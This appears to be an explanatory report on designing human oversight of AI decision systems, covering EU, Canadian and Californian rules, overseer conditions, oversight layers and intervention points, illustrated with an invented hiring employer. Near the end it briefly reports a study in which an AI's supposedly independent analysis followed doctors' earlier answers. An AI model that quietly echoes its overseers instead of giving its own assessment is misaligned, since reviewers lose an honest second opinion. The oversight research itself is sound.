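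Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would offer little protection if one click by a reviewer were enough to make a decision partly human. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

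The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's decision counted, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

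The judgment concerned credit scores, but its reasoning could well apply to the hypothetical employer. If the employer's reviewers almost always follow the rating, the rating may count as the decision even though a person sends the letter.

The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly", and the obvious measure, how often reviewers agree with the system, is misleading. Suppose excellent reviewers catch 45 of the 60 wrong ratings and never change a correct one. They will still agree with the system on 1,155 of 1,200 applications, or about 96%, compared with 100% for reviewers who approve everything unread. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers aren't using their own judgment, at least when the system is usually right. An authority would have to look at how the reviewers work, or at what they do when the rating is wrong.

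In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a tool to help organisations make human intervention meaningful. Its questions are grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and they cover time pressure on assessors and screen layout as well as formal authority. The tool is closer to an oversight specification than anything in the GDPR. However, it is guidance, and a court may disagree with the answers an organisation reaches by using it. The EDPS's checklist serves a similar purpose for the EU's own institutions.

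Article 22 also gives the employer a reason to review every application briefly rather than some of them properly. If its reviewers spent six minutes on every fourth application, the other 900 decisions a day would be solely automated. To involve a person in all 1,200, the employer must go back to 90 seconds per application. That may be enough time to consider all the relevant data for a short form, but probably not for a long application. To comply, the employer may have to hire more reviewers or use the system for fewer decisions.

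### Adding a human does not change the risk class

A decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a human is really involved in making it. A provider might hope that the AI Act works the same way, and that a system only advising a recruiter is not high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, reject the idea that human review stops a system from being high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* summarises the reasoning. Classification depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer changes neither. The provider must ensure human involvement because the system is high-risk, so that involvement cannot also be a reason for treating the system as low-risk.

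However, Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the kind of human involvement may help show that a system fits one of these exemptions, but that merely requiring human involvement is not enough. A tool that corrected the spelling in a recruiter's finished notes might be exempt, but the rating system would not be, because Article 6(3) does not exempt systems that profile people, and rating someone's suitability for a job is profiling.

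The European Commission's position seems right, because a nominal reviewer may do little. If promising human review lowered a system's risk class, a provider could avoid the duty to make that review effective just by promising it. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and the Omnibus now requires these to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well. They would be a natural place to explain "necessary support".

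### Two more explicit rules outside the EU

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, binds federal government departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. It would apply to the invented employer only if that employer were such a department. The department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score determines the system's level. The four levels range from I, where effects are brief and reversible, to IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual.

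The level then determines what people must do. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include defined points of human involvement, and a person must make the final decision. For example, a department could let a level II system reject job applicants on its own, but a person would have to make that decision if the system were level III. Training requirements also rise with the level. This rule is clearer than Singapore's matrix because it relies on a score rather than the organisation's own impression of whether harm is "high".

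A weakness of the scoring is that promising to let people override a system can help remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. Whether people can override the system is one of many mitigation questions, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% of the maximum, which is level III, would drop to about 47%, which is level II, and would no longer need a human to make the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines do not allow this kind of exchange.

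California defines human involvement itself. The state's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that use such technology for these decisions must, from January 2027, give people notice and information about it and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. The technology "substantially replaces" a human decision when a business uses the output without human involvement, and human involvement has three conditions. The person must:

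- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. In the invented example, a reviewer who looks only at the rating fails the second condition, and one who must ask a manager before changing it fails the third. The conditions resemble those in the European authorities' 2018 guidelines, but here they are part of the regulation itself.

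A business that meets the definition is exempt from the rules on automated decisions. This gives the employer a reason to make human review meaningful, but also a reason to overstate how thorough it is. The regulation sets no minimum time for "review and analyse", and the exemption applies whether or not reviewers catch any errors.

### What the law leaves to organisations

These rules give the most guidance on how much authority overseers need. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override an output and stop the system, and California and the European data protection authorities require that a reviewer be able to change the decision. An employer still has to decide which of its staff may stop the system, and whether a reviewer who often disagrees with the system will have to justify those disagreements.

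The law describes the kind of person who must review decisions, but it sets the number of reviewers only for biometric identification. California and the 2018 European guidelines call for reviewers to consider all the relevant information, so reviewing the rating alone is not enough. None of these provisions requires monthly figures for different groups of applicants, although the AI Act's duty to monitor for anomalies gives an employer good reason to collect them. The timing of review is fixed for biometric identification and for Canada's two upper levels. Elsewhere, the rules indirectly require review before a rejection letter is sent, because a person who first sees the rejection afterwards was not involved in the decision.

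Laws and standards leave support almost entirely unspecified. An employer can learn from the AI Act that support must be "necessary" and from the Dutch tool that time pressure matters, but must still decide for itself whether to allow 90 seconds or six minutes.

The law, like the early ethics frameworks, is least specific about how to tell whether oversight works. None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate or a limit on wrong overrides, or requires the employer to measure either. The clause in prEN 18229-3 on testing for automation bias may change this for providers, and inspectors will probably need their own test methods.

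## Who should oversee, and with what authority?

The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but an employer could meet all four requirements and still assign people who catch few errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold: the overseer can do something about the risk (causal power), knows when and how to do it (epistemic access), is in a fit state to do it (self-control) and wants to do it (fitting intentions).

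### One condition missing

Each condition can fail on its own, as it does for four reviewers at the invented employer.

Causal power is the ability to make enough of a difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if, for example, he corrects an electrician's rating on his screen because the system misread the dates of her apprenticeship, but the software still uses the original rating and sends the rejection. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a "pseudo-option". They also apply the term to workplaces where nobody normally acts on what the overseer does. A reviewer who can halt all 1,200 ratings has causal power even if he would face awkward questions afterwards, because the option is real, though unattractive. How much power is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that advises a university admissions committee, it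 may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report the fault to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. For example, a temporary worker with full authority to change ratings might see "unsuitable" beside a welder's application and leave it alone because she does not know that his foreign certificate is equivalent to the one the job requires. Overseers do not need perfect knowledge. A recruiter who knew the trade could correct this rating without understanding how the model works.

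An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. As an example of how she can lose it, Sterz and colleagues describe overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, an experienced recruiter with 240 applications to review each day reads the first hundred closely, but by the two-hundredth she is clicking "approve" while thinking about something else. The employer would gain little by replacing her, because her successor would have the same workload.

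An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A skilled and alert recruiter can lack them if he earns a bonus for filling posts quickly. He may recognise an underrated applicant but let the rejection stand because he already has enough people to interview. An overseer can also act from ill will, which is worse. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the high rankings of people of colour. A manager who judged overseers only by their number of overrides might consider him the most diligent.

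In this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, and the fourth makes that person effective. An employer therefore cannot make someone responsible just by naming them in a policy, and an overseer without power may end up with only the blame. The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in a drone crash scenario, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. The finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, not what they knew, but it suggests that taking away a reviewer's authority could also weaken her understanding of the cases.

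Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers. Accountability can do both. Having to explain their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but if they must file a report after every override and none after an approval, they may approve ratings they believe are wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, although designers may not be able to stop people who have bad ones.

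The four conditions are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and require "sufficient" power and knowledge, but they don't say how much is enough. After a reviewer misses an error, one can nearly always say that her epistemic access was insufficient. The conditions also describe individuals rather than teams, so five reviewers may all meet them and still be too few to read every application properly.

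### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues describe how to arrange overseers across an organisation. The task layer contains the job to be done, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. Around it is an oversight layer with its own people, tools and rules, which usually needs dividing into three:

- Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, or halt them, before they do harm.
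- Systemic overseers look at many outputs together. They can have the system retrained or redesigned, or change how people use it.
- Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. If a problem exceeds their powers, they pass it to another layer. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

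Real-time overseers are not enough, because each sees only a small share of the cases. Suppose that, in the invented example, badly scanned forms cause 10 of the day's 60 wrong ratings. Each of the five reviewers will see about two of these errors among 240 applications, and probably won't notice a pattern. Someone who sees all five reviewers' corrections could find dozens in a week.

Gaube and colleagues' template has entries for who works in each layer, what information they receive, what authority they have and how they report problems. The table shows these entries for the invented employer, with thresholds that are also invented.

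| Layer | Person | What they see | What they may do | To whom they escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Five reviewers, all recruiters who know the jobs | The application, the rating and the system's reasons for it, before the letter goes out | Change any rating without asking a manager; hold any unsent letters for one working day | The analyst, when the same fault appears twice in a day |
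| Systemic | One analyst, who has no posts to fill | Daily ratings by job, type of file and applicant group; every change the reviewers make | Stop the system for one job or type of file; demand a repair from the software company | The compliance officer, when a fault lasts a week or one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of another's |
| Compliance | One compliance officer, outside the recruitment department | The analyst's reports, applicants' complaints and any file on request | Suspend or restart the whole system; order a second look at past rejections | The chief executive, and the software company and authorities where the law requires it |

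The more an intervention disrupts recruitment, the fewer people are allowed to make it. Any reviewer can hold letters, because a day's delay does little harm and a hold is easy to undo. Only the compliance officer can suspend the whole system, since that would leave the recruiters with 1,200 unrated applications a day. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, she would also carry out the employer's duty to suspend a system that presents a risk. She needs a deputy who can act if a fault occurs while she is on holiday.

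Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for their own hiring case, the system that scores recorded interviews. A hiring manager oversees individual scores, a technician watches benchmarks for whole groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are matters of fairness. The exercise revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which two formally designated overseers share a duty and each assumes the other will act. Because the case was an illustration, they identified this weakness in a plan and did not observe it in a working office.

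Gaube and colleagues do not identify the two overseers, but the technician and the compliance officers seem the most likely pair. Both receive the hiring manager's reports and are allowed to stop the system, and they decide when to do so based on their own training, duties and discretion. If the manager reports that the system transcribes non-native speakers badly, the technician may see this as a fairness problem while the compliance officers see it as a technical fault.

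The invented employer's table reduces this risk because each report goes to one person and the table sets in advance when she must pass it on. Specifying what happens if she does nothing would also help. For example, a reviewer who has had no answer after two days might go straight to the compliance officer.

The template also has a weakness. Gaube and colleagues treat its entries as optional examples and advise organisations to concentrate on the layers they are responsible for. The software company and the employer could each complete it sensibly and leave out the same task, such as checking whether a new version of the system rates applicants differently. They would discover this only by comparing their answers.

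### Choosing the people

Whether the hypothetical employer needs recruiters or oversight specialists depends on the layer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards through reviews, audits or appeals. A doctor who uses an AI system to choose treatments is a first-degree overseer and must know both medicine and how to work with the system. An auditor of the same system may not need a full medical education, but does need enough statistics to detect biased recommendations. By the same reasoning, the employer's reviewers should be recruiters and its analyst should be good with figures.

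Laux infers from experiments on advice that experts may rely too much on their own judgment, whereas untrained overseers may defer too readily to an algorithm. An overconfident recruiter, for example, could do more harm by overriding correct recommendations than good by catching wrong ones.

Laux also points to people who are not usually seen as overseers. Whoever sets a system's thresholds influences all its decisions. If a manager at the invented employer raises the score that counts as "suitable", she may change more decisions in an afternoon than a reviewer does in a month, so the specification should cover her authority too.

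Oversight takes the least work when the overseer already uses the system, because a separate person would have to read each job application again. But Sterz and colleagues describe how the two roles can conflict. A human resources manager is supposed to invite only the best candidates to interview, and as overseer she must also prevent unfairness. If the only remedy is to invite more candidates who appear less suitable, she cannot do both jobs fully. It seems reasonable for recruiters to correct misread documents as they work, since accurate information serves both purposes. Someone who isn't responsible for filling posts should judge whether the system treats groups of applicants fairly.

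#### One reviewer or two?

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification. Laux notes that the provision gives no reason why two are better than one, and suggests reading the requirement as a guard against bad incentives. He compares it to a jury, quoting the criminologist John Braithwaite, "through numbers we institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible". Individual biases may also cancel out in a group. But a second reviewer will not cancel a bias that both reviewers share, and two people who see the same rating may both trust it too readily.

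Adding a second reader without adding staff also halves the time for each reading. If the five reviewers read all 1,200 applications twice, they have 45 seconds per reading instead of 90. Suppose that one reader with 90 seconds recognises 75% of the wrong ratings. Two independent readers who each recognise a share *d* will together recognise 1 − (1 − *d*)², so if haste reduces *d* below 50%, the pair will catch fewer errors than the single reader. If either of them may change a rating, and each wrongly overrides 2% of the 1,140 correct ones, the pair will also wrongly change about 45 a day, compared with 23 for a single reader.

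A less time-consuming arrangement uses the second reader only when the first wants to change a rating. A single reader who catches 45 errors and overrides 23 correct ratings a day would refer 68 cases, which take 1.7 hours to check at 90 seconds each. This would prevent some wrong overrides, but it could not catch the 15 errors that the first reader missed. It would also make disagreeing with the system more trouble than agreeing with it. The employer could correct this, and have some approvals checked too, by mixing in 68 approved ratings without telling the second reader which are which. Checking would then take 3.4 hours, or about a ninth of the team's day.

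### Who checks the overseers?

Laux argues that organisations should plan for overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through regular elections and independent courts, for example. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea. They are mainly for public bodies, although he thinks they may also be useful to private companies.

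Laux's principle of justification requires evidence that overseers can do the work. He largely follows the scholar Ben Green, who proposed that public bodies should justify an algorithm in writing and test how well people work with it before they adopt it, and he agrees at least where workable benchmarks exist. Most people will accept fewer deaths as a measure of safety, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a report on fairness could give a false impression of certainty.

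Another principle, periodical mandates, concerns independence. Even an auditor from outside the company may not be independent if the company chooses and pays them, because they could lose the next commission by writing a severe report. Laux therefore suggests rotating auditors. But each new auditor has to learn how to examine these systems, so he recommends some rotation together with a minimum standard of competence.

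Outside reviewers can have real authority over a decision, though usually only after it has taken effect. At Meta, human moderators review some of the posts that automated systems flag, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. The invented employer would probably do best to keep its five reviewers inside, where they know the jobs and can act before a letter goes out, and have someone outside the recruitment department check their work.

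One objection is cost. Rereading 60 of the day's applications at six minutes each would take a second-degree overseer six hours, so the employer would need to add a sixth person to a team of five reviewers. The sample would contain only about three wrong ratings a day, fewer than one per reviewer, so it would take weeks to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux acknowledged that testing every policy is slow and very costly, whereas checklists are quick and cheap. He would still prefer researchers to evaluate each policy before anyone relied on it.

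The other objection is delay, which matters more for some tasks than others. Most applicants could wait another day for an answer, but a patient with bleeding in the brain cannot wait for a second committee. A hospital may therefore have to let one doctor act alone, with a review afterward.

There is a strong case for having someone independent check the reviewers, because otherwise the employer has only the reviewers' word that they read the applications. Each further level, starting with someone to check that checker, costs about as much and probably finds less. Most organisations could reasonably stop at one level and spend the remaining money on giving reviewers more time.

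### Developers of general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have too many uses for their developers to assign a reviewer to each. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice instead calls for developers of the most advanced models to allocate responsibility for "systemic risks", such as major accidents and loss of control over a model. The Code's lead drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Measure 8.1, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, defines four responsibilities.

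| Responsibility | The work | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or an independent council |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development, with managers below them |
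| Risk support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Risk assurance | Assuring the supervisory board or council that risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A developer that allocates responsibilities this way, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

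"Oversight" means something different here than in the hiring example. The board committee supervises how the company manages risk and does not have to look at a model's output. Measure 8.1 assigns duties as far down as operational managers, but it does not specify who reads a worrying output outside working hours or whether that person may switch anything off.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help explain why the roles are separate. The head of research has the causal power to change a model but also a reason to release it on time. A chief risk officer with no products to deliver is more likely to have fitting intentions, but Measure 8.1 gives this officer no veto over a release, so the officer may have to persuade the head of research or go to the board. Measure 8.2 should help, since it requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for everyone with one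 of the four responsibilities. Measure 8.3 adds a "healthy risk culture", and one suggested sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report for the European Commission published in October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, describes how the measure reflects best practices in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. It also notes that developers must describe how they allocate responsibility for risk in the safety framework that the Code requires them to write.

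A framework can mention responsibilities without assigning them to anybody. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, a score of 50% on whether it had clearly defined risk owners. NVIDIA stated in its framework that roles and responsibilities were clearly defined, but did not identify any risk owners.

Developers may use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. However, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains, following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with an official technical standard. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures.

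Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these powers are necessary but insufficient, because developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She wants developers to disclose these choices publicly. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams would have insider access without depending on the developer for their pay, but after a few years of working alongside the developer's staff, they might need rotating as much as Laux's auditors do.

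## At which points in the workflow should a person step in?

The reviewers, analyst and compliance officer in the invented example have the authority to act, but they have to act in time, usually before the rejection letter goes out.

### A loop with a deadline

Gaube and colleagues find four steps in every layer of oversight: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. After intervening, overseers go back to monitoring, because the intervention has changed the situation and may not have worked.

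Suppose a reviewer sees "unsuitable" beside a bus driver's application and notices that the system has recorded no driving licence, although the applicant attached a scan of one. So far she has only monitored the system. She then assesses the risk that a qualified driver will lose an interview. She decides to change this one rating rather than hold the day's letters, makes the change, and checks that the letter has changed too. If the system misses three more scanned licences by lunchtime, she repeats these steps, and this time she calls the analyst.

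Overseers in other layers take the same steps more slowly. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a false finding and immediately corrects the patient's report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of such errors, and a governance committee may then limit the system to certain groups of patients.

Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and a possible failure limits what anyone can do, so all four steps have to fit between the output and the harm. If the employer's software sends each letter five minutes after the rating, a reviewer who needs eight minutes for an application will always be too late. The employer could solve this without hiring anyone by sending the letters the next morning.

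### Five intervention points

An intervention point is a defined moment in a workflow when an overseer can or must act. The table compares five of them for the invented employer.

| Intervention point | What it can prevent | What it costs | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output: a recruiter rates the application, then sees the system's rating | A wrong rating colouring the recruiter's own judgment | A full human assessment of every case, so the system saves little time | Once the recruiter has seen the rating |
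| Approving before the output takes effect: no letter leaves until a reviewer confirms the rating | Any error that the reviewer recognises | Some time for every case, and a delay for every applicant | Once the letter has gone |
| Responding to an alert: a reviewer reads the applications that software flags | Errors that the alert picks up | False alarms, and the work of building a good alert | When the alert comes after the letter, or never comes |
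| Watching continuously: a supervisor follows the ratings as they appear | Sudden, visible faults, such as an update that makes every driver "unsuitable" | One person's whole attention, usually for nothing | When harm follows faster than a person can react |
| Reviewing samples afterwards: the analyst rereads some of last month's applications | Repetition of the same fault | Little time per decision | For applicants already rejected, unless the employer can reopen their cases |

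The last three points roughly match the categories of measure in the draft European standard prEN 18229-3.

Approval puts every error in front of a person, but the person may not stop even the worst ones. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants monitored an algorithm's estimates of people's performance and could adjust them. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they changed it by less. The paper concludes that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". Approval is also slow, which is a particular problem with AI agents that take many actions.

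Continuous monitoring suits processes in which a fault is visible and leaves a person time to react. It is hard to sustain, as the EDPS illustrates with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone instead of the road. Investigators also blamed the company's design, which did too little to ensure she was paying attention.

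Alerts mean that people don't have to watch the system themselves, but oversight then depends on how good the alerts are. If most are false alarms, reviewers will learn to dismiss them. When somebody misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the organisation let the alert burden grow so large, rather than why that person failed to stop the accident.

Reviewing a sample afterwards costs little, but the EDPS objects to relying on it, mainly because the harm may already have happened and people outside the sample get no correction, even if the system treated them the same way. It therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, more checking where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and a procedure for fixing the problems reviewers find. The employer could also keep a list of rejected applicants whom it could still invite if it discovers a fault.

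### How to spend 1,800 minutes

The employer cannot use all five points for every application. Its reviewers have thirty hours a day between them, enough to spend either 90 seconds on every application or eight minutes on each of 225. Suppose that reviewers recognise 40% of wrong ratings when they spend 90 seconds on an application, and 80% when they spend eight minutes. Suppose also that software can flag 225 applications containing 70% of the day's 60 wrong ratings.

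| | All 1,200, 90 seconds each | 225 flagged, eight minutes each | 225 random, eight minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings that reviewers see | 60 | 42 | about 11 |
| Wrong ratings that they catch | 24 | about 34 | 9 |
| Wrong ratings that stand | 36 | about 26 | 51 |
| Correct ratings that they could spoil | 1,140 | 183 | about 214 |

Careful review of a random selection is by far the worst use of reviewers' time if the aim is to catch today's errors. Reviewing the flagged applications is the best, but only because enough of the errors are in them. If a share *f* of the errors are in flagged applications, reviewers catch 60 × *f* × 0.8 errors, compared with 60 × 0.4 when they review everything. Reviewing only flagged applications therefore catches more errors only if *f* is more than 0.4/0.8, or one half.

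All of these figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to most of them. If reviewers could recognise 60% of errors in 90 seconds, perhaps because the forms are short, reviewing everything would catch 36 errors, more than targeting would. Targeting would also do worse than reviewing everything if flagged errors were unusually hard to recognise. An application that is hard for the software to assess may well be hard for a recruiter too, and if reviewers recognised 55% of the errors in flagged cases, targeting would catch only 23. The calculation also assumes that reviewers work as well in their last hour as in their first.

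The 70% is the most fragile assumption because the employer cannot check it by looking only at flagged applications. Reviewers might find 34 errors there every day and feel that the flags work well, whether the other 975 applications contain 18 errors or 80. To find out, someone has to read some of the unflagged applications. If the reviewers used 25 of their 225 places for a random sample of these, they would catch about one unflagged error every three days. That is few errors for the effort, but after a few months the employer would have a rough idea of what the flags miss.

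The comparison leaves out wrong overrides, which strengthen the case for targeting. If reviewers wrongly change 3% of the correct ratings they see, reviewing every application adds 34 errors and removes 24, so the employer ends the day with 70 wrong ratings instead of 60. Reviewing only the flagged applications, with the same rate of wrong overrides, adds five or six errors and leaves about 32 wrong ratings. People in experiments often override correct outputs. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Reviewers may override more readily when they know that software has flagged a case, but they could wrongly change up to 18% of the correct ratings among flagged applications before they did more harm than good.

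Targeting also leaves 975 applications a day that nobody reads, which is a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR if any of them are rejected. The employer could automatically advance unflagged applicants to interview and have a person review every rejection, but the time available for each review would then depend on the number of rejections.

### Sending people the cases the system is unsure of

The AI system itself could flag ratings for review. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each output, and the employer could send reviewers the 225 ratings with the lowest scores.

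A simple threshold depends only on how likely the system is to be right. In research on "learning to defer", the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and passes on a case when the person has the better chance. For example, suppose the system is 70% likely to rate a badly scanned form correctly and a recruiter is 90% likely to. The system should hand the form over. With a borderline applicant, the system might be only 60% likely to be right but the recruiter 55%, so the system should keep the case. A threshold that passed on the first case would also pass on this one, even though the recruiter is more likely to get it wrong. To make these estimates, the system needs records of the reviewers' past decisions and of the right answers, which an employer may not have. The estimates would also become outdated when the reviewers changed.

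What reviewers see with each case matters, as well as which cases are routed to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking cases where the model's confidence was 62% or less. When raters saw only the evidence that the AI had gathered, with search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the model had got right. On cases it had got wrong, their accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, which was not a significant change. Every other form of assistance in the study either failed to help when the model was right or did harm when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had less success showing people the model's two most likely answers on low-confidence cases. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but not significantly where it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.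 An employer that sends uncertain applications to reviewers might therefore show them the relevant passages without the AI's rating.

Routing by confidence cannot catch confident errors. If the system is 98% confident in a wrong rating, the application never reaches a reviewer. This can happen even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. In the calculation above, 18 of the 975 unflagged ratings (1.8%) are wrong, which is about the error rate one should expect at 98% confidence.

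Confidence scores that are too high do more damage, because the errors may then repeatedly affect the same group of people. Suppose the system has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants who took several years off to raise children. It may give these ratings high confidence scores because they fit the pattern in its data. Reviewers who are sent the low-confidence ratings would see almost none of these, however carefully they read.

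The employer therefore needs some flags that do not depend on the system's own confidence score. In the hiring case by Gaube and colleagues, a separate tool warns the hiring manager when an interview recording has poor audio or its transcript has a high error rate. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The invented employer could flag every scanned form and every career break, whatever the confidence score. Such rules catch only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, so the employer would still need the random selection.

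### Before or after seeing the output?

A reviewer who forms her own view first has something to compare the system's rating with. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps people deal with wrong outputs. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness testimonies, with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the last case. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment.

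In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43.2% of them chose the correct answer at the confirm-or-modify step, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern.

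Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the wrong assessment, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as inaccurate. A "medium" rating would not settle a court case, but it could be useful in hiring if it meant that a second recruiter looked at the application. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which the human judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles disagreements.

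In the newest test, judging independently before seeing AI advice improved final decisions when the advice was misleading. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers in China to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. With misleading advice, 53.5% of final answers were correct when participants judged first, compared with 37.3% when they saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the participants were students working on written scenarios.

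The two studies' results may differ because of the last screen participants saw. Agudo and colleagues ended with buttons to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, whereas Yan's participants entered their own final answer. Neither study tested this explanation, but asking reviewers to enter a rating instead of clicking "confirm" would be a small change for the employer.

Professionals who make a judgment before seeing an AI system's output still move towards that output afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-ray images gave a diagnosis and then received AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, and by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own earlier estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's in their final estimates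 (coefficients of 0.55 and 0.44). They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer.

Two other studies found no overall advantage in judging first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had 70 doctors work through difficult diagnoses with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it was helping, so they had little need to be protected from its opinion. The study also found signs that when the AI received the doctor's answers first, its supposedly independent analysis followed them. An employer that wants an independent second opinion should not give the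 system the reviewer's rating.

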